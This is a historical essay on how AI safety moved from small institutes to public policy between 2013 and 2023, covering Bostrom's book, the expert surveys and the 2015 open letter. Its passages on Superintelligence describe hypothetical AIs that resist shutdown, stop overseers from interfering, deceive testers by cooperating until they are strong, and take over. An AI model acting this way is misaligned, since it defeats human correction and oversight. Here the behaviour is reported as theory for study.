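# How AI safety became a public policy concern, 2013 to 2023

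## AI safety in 2013, and how a worry becomes a policy concern

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), especially from systems that act against their makers' intentions or that people misuse. In 2013 it was the work of a few small institutes that relied largely on private donations and had little contact with governments. By the end of 2023 it appeared in an American executive order, an EU law whose text negotiators had just settled, and a declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU. The intervening years brought a bestselling book, several open letters, substantial philanthropic funding and the release of ChatGPT, but it is not obvious how much each contributed to the change.

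*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) defines it slightly more generally, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system could serve its owner perfectly and still do great damage to everyone else. *Superintelligence* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a Cambridge centre on the subject, said in an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that he counted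 any permanent and drastic cut in humanity's potential to flourish, even if people survive it.

*AI ethics* is work on the harms of AI already in use, such as biased hiring software or police surveillance, and it has its own researchers and institutions. Whether it is part of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that many researchers would define AI safety as any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, which would clearly include work on bias and privacy, but often talk as if the term covered only catastrophes from future systems. They argue for the broad definition, partly because the way a field is defined affects whom officials treat as experts and invite to speak. One objection is that a label covering every harm gives a funder or a ministry very little guidance. In 2013 this dispute had hardly begun, and the most committed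 institute still called its subject "Friendly AI".

### An old worry

The worry was as old as the computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, said that thinking machines, once built, should be expected to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the modern problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he imagined a machine that learns to win war games under rules that do not match what the country really wants. It might win on points while sacrificing national survival. (Half a century later a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, remarked in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on how closely such passages matched the forum's own discussions.) In 1965 I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and friend of Turing,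 argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human intellect could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge drew on Good in his 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which technical progress becomes too fast to follow, and named human extinction as a possible outcome. None of this produced a research field. As Burden and colleagues recount, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who later co-founded one of the three institutes, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" in his book *Our Final Century*.

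### Three institutes

The oldest of them began in 2000, when Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It first meant to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. According to the institute's own announcement, MIRI (2013), Singularity University bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It published its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, although Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012.

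The institute changed its focus along with its name. For years it had mainly done outreach, but in early 2013 it decided to concentrate on technical research. At the end of that year, only one of its five full-time staff, Yudkowsky, was a researcher, according to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. To compensate, it held five workshops, which 35 researchers attended. Of these researchers, fifteen had doctorates, three held university posts at the level of assistant professor or above, and almost all were under 30.

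Their work was closer to mathematical logic than to engineering. One of the main problems, the "Löbian obstacle", concerns an AI that rewrites its own code. Suppose that it accepts a rewrite only if it can prove the new version safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to trust that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove this in general about a system as strong as itself. The AI therefore cannot approve a new version that reasons as well as it does, at least by this route. The workshops made some progress on such questions, but the senior researchers MIRI hoped to win over commonly complained that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding.

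MIRI's income was small and came from a narrow circle. The fundraising part of its *2013 in Review* (2014) lists gifts totaling about $1.66 million for the twelve months from March 2013. Almost a third came from a single cryptocurrency donation by the programmer Jed McCaleb. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $100,000. The institute received no money from foundation grants. When it asked its larger donors how they had first come across it, 21 of the roughly 35 who answered named Yudkowsky's blog posts, and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI concluded that it was very hard to raise money from people who had not already spent a long time with these ideas.

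Unlike MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of a university. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on technology. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, FHI received a small portion of the more than £70 million Martin had given the university. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history and openly a partial one, describes early years in which three salaried researchers and the director wrote about the ethics of human enhancement, partly because funders would pay for that. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed provided £1.2 million from 2012 to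 2014, and the reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on risk in the insurance industry, which was unrelated to AI. Spread evenly over those years, the two sources come to a little over £600,000 for 2013.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was only a proposal when Rees, Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price announced it in November 2012. CSER's copy of the announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, describes the three as coming together to "propose" a centre. They had neither premises nor long-term funding. The centre became official about nine months later, in 2013. A Cambridge humanities institute agreed to host it, Tallinn supplied seed money, and an FHI employee became its part-time acting manager, as he explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. A full research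 team had to wait for a grant, but the founders could lend the subject their standing immediately. Price told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern" and that he wanted to bring it into respectable science, as Hui reported in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012). Stephen Hawking soon joined the advisory board.

The three institutes were in different places but belonged to one network of acquaintances, so the field was narrower than their number suggests. Tallinn paid for two of the institutes. Dewey had been a research associate of MIRI before FHI hired him, and FHI hosted MIRI's November 2013 workshop. LessWrong, where many of MIRI's donors had started reading, grew out of a blog that FHI had helped to launch. The network could move quickly and share staff, but outsiders could easily ignore it.

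### Deep learning, and the money that came later

Meanwhile, in 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The idea was decades old, but faster hardware now made it possible to build networks with many layers, hence the name "deep learning". Such systems went on to play Atari games and to beat a world champion at Go. According to figures that Burden and colleagues reproduce, the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until around 2010, and then began to double roughly every six months. This progress made powerful AI look nearer. It also meant that AI safety theory, which concerned idealised agents reasoning from axioms, did not describe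 the systems engineers were now building, whose goals nobody had written down in a form that anyone could check.

Experts already took the prospect of human-level AI more seriously than the "flakey" label suggests. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median answers were a 10% chance of AI reaching human-level intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. But these answers are about when human-level AI might arrive, and someone could accept all of them and still see no particular danger.

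Much of the money that later expanded the field came through *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how a given sum or career can do the most good. It took shape around 2010, with Oxford as one of its centres. Many of its first followers gave to global health charities. Others reasoned that a risk to every future generation is enormous in scale, and that if hardly anyone works on it, one more researcher or dollar should make a large difference. This argument supports work on AI only if AI poses such a risk and extra work can reduce it, and critics have continued to dispute both premises.

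The movement's largest source of grants for AI safety was still taking shape in 2013. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, ran a research project called GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In its review of the year, GiveWell (2014) planned first steps towards separating the project from its other work, and perhaps renaming it. The project became Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, by the EA Forum's count, and FHI more than $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. One grant to FHI in 2018, of £13.3 million, was over five times what the Martin school had provided from 2006 to 2014. Sandberg writes that much of that grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty limited and then froze hiring, and FHI closed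 in April 2024.

### How a problem reaches government

Researchers and donors can build a field without attracting government attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain *agenda-setting*, the process by which some problems and not others come to be treated as matters for government. He studied health and transport policy, interviewing officials, lobbyists and others in Washington over several years. He described three streams that run mostly separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years and often before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which covers elections, the public mood and changes of government. Action becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon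 called a *policy window*. Because windows close quickly, he gave a large role to "policy entrepreneurs", who keep a proposal ready and attach it to a problem when the moment comes.

American drug law shows how this works. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and drafted a bill that would, among other things, require companies to prove that their medicines worked. By the summer of 1962 his opponents had greatly weakened it. Then the press reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and that a single reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. With congressional elections months away, Congress passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it that October. The law's best-known rule, that companies must prove a drug is effective,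 had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The scandal made the bill urgent, but much of the law came from Kefauver's earlier proposal.

Kingdon's account has weaknesses. It is based on the federal government of one country, and policy windows are much easier to identify after a law has passed than before. But it helps explain what AI safety lacked in 2013. Few people outside a small circle saw a problem, and no accident had made others notice one. There was no political opportunity to act. Less obviously, there were hardly any policies to enact. MIRI was producing theorems, and Pueyo later complained that the literature treated superintelligence as the technical challenge of matching a machine's goals to its programmer's, and left the economic and political system around it unexamined. A sympathetic minister who asked for a draft bill in 2013 would probably have been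 given research to read instead. AI safety gained an early foothold in government in 2014, when Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, both of the Oxford circle, contributed a piece on managing existential risk from emerging technologies to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

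## Superintelligence and the public warnings of 2014

In 2013 a newcomer had to piece together the case for worrying about AI from blog posts, conference papers and a few edited volumes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published by Oxford University Press in the summer of 2014, set it out in one place. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, called it by far the best work on the subject to date. Bostrom argued against what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that people can safely ignore the future risks of AI for now. Refuting that view requires much less than proof that disaster is coming. Bostrom said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict when one would happen.

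### The argument of the book

Bostrom began with how something far more intelligent than people might come to exist. Scientists might scan a human brain and run it as software, enhance human intelligence genetically, connect brains to computers, or link people and machines into very capable networks. Or programmers might build an AI directly, which he thought the most plausible route. A digital mind would have large advantages over a biological one, because its owners could copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and faster processors. Bostrom also adopted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a steadily improving machine might pass through the human range quickly.

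How quickly is the question of "takeoff". A slow takeoff from human level to superintelligence would last decades or longer, and a fast one days or even hours. Bostrom treated the speed as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he called optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance:

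dI/dt = O / R

While people do the improving, the effort applied to the system (O) grows only as fast as they can hire researchers and buy computers. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work itself, and O rises with its intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and the difficulty of further improvement (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows only linearly. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on how R changes as the system improves, which nobody had measured. Bostrom accepted that a slow takeoff was possible but thought people should take a fast or moderate one seriously, because a single project might then get far enough ahead to impose its machine's goals on the world before anyone could respond.

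This was the most disputed part of the book at the time, and Brundage collected three objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve them all, and that innovation is spread over too many people for one project to outpace everyone else. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the link between O and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that AI might hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which would mean that R rises steeply. Neither side had refuted the other. Even if the rest of Bostrom's argument is right, the objections affect how dangerous the transition would be, because a slower and more widely shared takeoff would leave more time to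 notice mistakes.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argued that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. This was his answer to the common objection that a really intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. He allowed some exceptions; for example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, not about how likely engineers are to build a machine with a terrible goal.

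Other philosophers examined Bostrom's thesis. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and in the physical world. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a chapter-by-chapter blog series on the book, pointed out that Bostrom's replies to critics relied heavily on the idea that programmers could give a machine stable final goals that overrode everything else. Burden and colleagues later questioned whether a superintelligence must choose whatever best serves its goals, as Bostrom's machines do, since people, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously behave that way.

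According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, which developed earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal, so parts of a superintelligence's behavior may be predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything. A machine is more likely to achieve its aim if it continues to exist, if nobody changes the aim, and if it becomes more intelligent and acquires better technology and more resources. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice or any interest in people, it has a reason to turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, and to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Telling it to make exactly one million and then stop may not help, because it can never be completely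 certain that it has counted correctly and could keep gathering resources to check. Bostrom added that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by seizing more resources, so the argument about resources is strongest where one machine is already more powerful than its rivals.

Testing the machine before release would not show whether it shared its makers' aims. A machine that cooperated only because this served its goal would behave just like one that shared those aims until it was strong enough to do better without people, and then it would stop cooperating. The makers might instead confine it, for instance by building an "oracle" that only answers questions, but Bostrom found that this and most other appealing precautions were surprisingly dangerous. They might try to write down the right goal, but the machine would do what they literally asked. Armstrong's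 example was an AI told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

Even an off switch is hard to design. Burden and colleagues describe a later result by Nate Soares and others about an AI that assigns a value to every outcome, including its own shutdown. The AI will resist shutdown if it values it too little, and will try to make its overseers press the button if it values it too much. If its designers adjust the values so that it is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

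Bostrom offered much less guidance on what governments should do. He proposed that society slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found the first principle hard to disagree with but noted that the book gave little idea of which technologies to slow down, or how. In Kingdon's terms, Bostrom had made the problem much clearer but had not supplied a policy.

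### Famous names

The documentary film-maker James Barrat had already published a popular account, *Our Final Invention*, in October 2013. Its title came from I. J. Good's remark about the last invention people need ever make. Barrat had been an enthusiast at first, and traced his change of mind to an interview with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead.

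Far more people heard of the subject through an article in April 2014 by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They timed it to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (Hawking, 2014) appeared first, in the Huffington Post, and The Independent printed another version on 1 May. In the second version, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". They said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. Hawking, Tegmark and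 Russell themselves sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, Cambridge's CSER, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted when it announced the article, and Tegmark had just helped to found another, the Future of Life Institute.

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in early August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC on 2 December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015, placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well, and thought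 the danger would come a few decades later.

The press reported the famous names and the frightening phrases, but usually left out the reasoning. TechRadar, for example, ran *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, though Hawking and his co-authors had mentioned Siri only as a minor product of a commercial race that would lead to much bigger things. By December the subject had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Brundage complained that many rebuttals tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, although Bostrom had argued that the safety problem might be hard enough to need decades of work.

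A better complaint, made in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015), was that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and had never worked substantially on the technology. This is correct, and a good reason not to count their remarks as technical evidence. The complaint does not apply to Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, but The Independent's headline began with Hawking's name.

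One of these remarks touched on policy. In the same October appearance, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He did not say what a regulator would do, and newspapers gave much more attention to his remark about the demon. Burden and colleagues suggest only that the publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because deep learning was making AI more impressive in the same months.

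### Two surveys of the experts

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, had already polled researchers, and their poll is the source of the forecast dates for human-level AI mentioned earlier. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe their method in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and at two meetings on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, machines with abilities as broad as a person's), to the Greek AI association, and to the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They asked when there would be machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and then how likely various long-run effects on humanity would be if such machines existed.

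| Group | Replies / invitations | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability that the effect is bad or extremely bad | Part of that for "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| AGI meetings | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
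| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these people were much gloomier than the rest. The most cited authors gave a mean probability of 60% to a good or extremely good outcome. Respondents may also have been partly self-selected. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to offer well-founded predictions. The figures for effects are also easy to misread. *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015),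 by the security company Sophos, seems to treat the average probability of 18% as a share of experts. An average of 18% could mean that every expert gave 18%, or that a small minority were nearly certain of disaster and the rest saw no danger.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). Eighty Fellows replied. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks, according to Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Nobody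 chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore that 92.5% of respondents saw no threat in the foreseeable future.

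Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had, and more than half of the highly cited authors who answered gave at least a 15% chance that AI's effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni had treated that answer as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom also expected later dates than the experts in his own poll. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we could ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change that were more than 25 years away.

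The same answers could support both readings because they were about timing, and each side added its own view of what timing implies. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000. Etzioni assumed that a danger so far off is not a threat that anyone need discuss now. Dafoe and Russell assumed that a distant danger can still need early work if it is severe and preparing for it takes long enough. No Fellow had said anything about either assumption. Walsh thought that Etzioni's results looked similar to the earlier poll's if one compared them with the dates for a 90% chance, but that the question was too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to show much. (His own survey in 2017 of 200 authors from general AI conferences put the 50% date at 2061, which does suggest that the AGI enthusiasts had pulled the earlier figure forward.)

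Dafoe and Russell argued more convincingly about whether superintelligence was a threat, but their evidence was also thin. "More than half" of the highly cited respondents could be as few as 15 people. Dafoe and Russell also gave little weight to the quarter of Fellows who answered "never", the only reply that flatly contradicts Bostrom, saying only that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

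### The early sceptics

Etzioni also argued, without relying on a survey, that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution. A program can be extremely good at a task without setting its own aims or acting unless someone tells it to. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, made a similar point in a blog post in November 2014. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. People who did so, he argued, confused real advances in one part of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) includes this quotation in its survey of such arguments.

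Dafoe and Russell replied that a system could be dangerous without being sentient or malevolent, if it was better than people at achieving an objective that people had specified badly. The objection about autonomy is stronger, but the distinction between intelligence and autonomy has not held up well as a description of what developers would choose to build. Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that pursues its goal through a long series of actions in the world, and in 2014 the most impressive neural networks recognised images. Engineers did not have to go further, but they always had a commercial reason to, because an assistant that can carry out a whole task is worth more than one that only answers questions. Companies have since built such systems. A reviewer in 2025, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, described asking an AI to modify a computer game, which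 it did on the first try.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the debate its most quoted line in March 2015, when he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the future is too uncertain for anyone to do useful work on such a remote problem, while AI raises plenty of clearly defined ones now. Russell later replied that nobody is planning to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He said a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

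Russell's answer addresses the analogy better than the uncertainty. The computer scientist Michael Littman made the argument from uncertainty more carefully, in an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote. He did not object to raising awareness, but compared designing specific safety mechanisms for an unknown kind of AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of the car. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who write as advocates of AI safety, respond that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, so waiting is risky. Both points have some force, since much of the theory from those years did not fit the neural networks that engineers later built, but the more general worries about badly specified objectives and machines that resist correction still applied to them.

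### What later books added

Later popular books on the subject moved some way from Bostrom's approach. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), written for general readers, begins with a story about a company that secretly builds a superintelligence and uses it to take over the world's media and politics. It then describes about a dozen possible future societies, from a benevolent dictatorship run by an AI to a zoo in which machines keep a few humans. Bostrom had concentrated on avoiding the worst outcome, while Tegmark also asked readers which of the survivable outcomes they would want, which is as much a political question as an engineering one.

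In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed a way around the problem of writing down the right goal. He argued that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would also have a reason to let someone switch it off, because it could treat that person's reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad for them. The reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and it depends on people knowing reasonably well what is good for them.

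In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI that does not share human values, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. He presented these figures as personal judgements, but they gave officials who already planned for pandemics a way to compare AI with risks they knew. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) similarly linked AI safety to problems familiar to readers concerned with AI ethics. Christian, a science writer, reported on software that scored defendants unfairly and on game-playing programs that found absurd ways to collect points, and treated both as cases of a system learning something other than what its makers intended.

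The bleakest of these books came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and cannot specify what those systems will end up wanting. In a favourable review of the same title, Adler, who has worked in AI safety for nearly a decade, compares this to alchemy and explains why Yudkowsky and Soares take no comfort from ordinary engineering experience. A space agency that loses a probe can try again, but they think nobody would survive a failed first attempt to control a superintelligence. Bostrom had mostly asked for research, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work on superintelligence altogether. MIRI's position, set out in *The Problem*, is that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not.

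The demand depends on the claim that there will be only one try, which other safety researchers dispute. In a 2019 conversation that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, Rohin Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and expected people to learn from those failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. His optimism depends on a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems would apply to one strong enough to escape control.

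## The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the first research grants, 2015

At the end of 2014, the best-known warnings about AI came from people who did not build it, and some of the people building it felt that the coverage had maligned their field. A new organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), tried to bring the two groups together. Between January and July 2015, it held a private conference, published an open letter that leading AI researchers signed, and chose the winners of the first open competition for AI safety grants.

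Five people founded FLI: Tallinn, Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's own *Our history* dates it to May, when the founders launched the institute at MIT with a panel discussion chaired by the actor Alan Alda. FLI's mission covered powerful new technologies in general, and volunteers did all its work. Tallinn was already giving money to MIRI and CSER.

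### A conference without journalists

FLI's first conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided money and organisational support, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). About 80 people attended, according to FLI's review of the year. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would pass on a participant's remarks without permission. After the headlines of the previous autumn, AI researchers had good reason to keep stray comments about human extinction out of the newspapers. Because of the rule, outsiders know the meeting mainly from its programme, its guest list and the slides that speakers chose to publish, and cannot tell who changed whose mind.

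The scientific organising committee had eleven members, most of them established figures in AI. They included Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and the co-author of Russell's textbook. The three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier, were also members: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, which probably made it easier for other AI researchers to accept an invitation.

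The organisers gave the most contentious subject one session out of five. The others covered a general overview, the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and law and ethics, with long afternoon breaks for discussion on the beach. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others spoke about how and when someone might create human-level AI, and the programme told speakers to leave machine goals and ethics until four o'clock. The afternoon session had the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and then Legg, whose company was trying to build general AI, sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and with Vinge, who had written the essay on the singularity. Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell and the three DeepMind founders all appear in the group photograph. So does Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, who helped Musk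 and others to found OpenAI that December. (Norvig is not among the people named in it.)

### What the letter left out

FLI published its open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that day, and the total has since passed 11,000. FLI hosts the short, mild text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should therefore study how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

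Tegmark circulated the open letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging the field. The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "regulation", and its signatories did not say when human-level AI might arrive or ask anyone to slow down. People from both groups signed it, including Etzioni, Hawking, Musk and several of MIRI's staff. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, also signed.

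This sort of agreement had a precedent. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz and Selman chaired a panel of AI researchers on the field's long-term future. Most of its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Thousands of people signed the letter on similar terms, so a signature was weak evidence of what experts believed. Etzioni signed in January 2015 and, without contradicting himself, announced in September 2016 that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. But the letter did show that a prominent AI researcher could now support safety research in public without embarrassment, which had not been obvious a year earlier.

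Other organisers also played down the more alarming possibilities. CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities institute that hosted CSER, mentioned human-level AI only towards the end of its account of the letter, and said that it was luckily still decades or possibly centuries away. FLI was less guarded when it addressed researchers seeking grants. Its call for proposals that same month, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), repeated the warning from the Hawking and Russell article that human-level AI might be the last big event in human history. FLI also promised priority to work that would keep AI safe even if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities".

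### One agenda for two time scales

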